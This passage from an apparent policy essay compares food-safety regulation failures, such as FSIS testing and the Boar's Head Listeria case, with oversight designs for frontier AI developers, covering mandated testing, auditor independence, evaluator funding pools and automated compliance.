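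| Developers must run certain tests and report all relevant results | ConAgra and Maple Leaf had warnings that officials did not use | Officials must protect secrets and have time to analyse the results |
| Outsiders also run their own tests | Maryland found *Listeria* in a Boar's Head product after FSIS's monthly tests had missed the problem | Testing is expensive and needs sensitive access |
| The law sets triggers and deadlines for action | FSIS put 57 of 60 suspensions on hold and often left cases open for months | A badly chosen trigger could delay a safe model or miss a dangerous one |
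| The law protects employees and contractors who report problems | FSIS said it had no power to protect plant workers who reported falsified records | Some reports will be mistaken or reveal secrets |
| Independent auditors examine the regulator | GAO and USDA's Inspector General uncovered many of HACCP's failures | Auditors need legal access, and agencies can ignore their advice |

The evidence is weaker for requiring regulators to approve a framework before a company uses it. Someone would have to read the plan, but Canada's experience suggests that officials can approve one with serious gaps. Requiring approval could also discourage developers from updating a framework when they learn something new. An expert review soon after each major change might provide much of the same benefit with less delay.

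Publishing a marked-up list of changes would be among the easiest improvements. Anthropic already does this for its main safety policy. Zhu checked one revision of that policy in full and found that the markings showed all five material changes among 61 commitments. Readers who relied only on the company's written summaries would have missed two of those changes.

Outside evaluators also need some independence from the companies they assess. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites a two-year randomized trial of environmental audits, in which auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool rather than by the firm they were auditing. It also cites an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, which found that auditors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. Rotating evaluators would reduce this leniency, but each new team would need time to learn a developer's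 systems, and few organisations can do these evaluations.

Developers could fund such a pool through a levy. The Cato Institute (2026) suggests that accredited evaluators could test models under a public backstop, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises private regulatory bodies in finance. A Lawfare article proposes making membership of an industry body compulsory, because competition pushes companies to cut corners on safety. Either design would still need a government agency with the staff to notice when the private body was too lenient.

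These costs may fall. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect future AI systems to perform many compliance tasks cheaply and with little human help. An AI system could compare versions of a framework or look for patterns in thousands of test results, which nobody at Maple Leaf did. But if developers use their own models for this, outside evaluators will have to check those models too.
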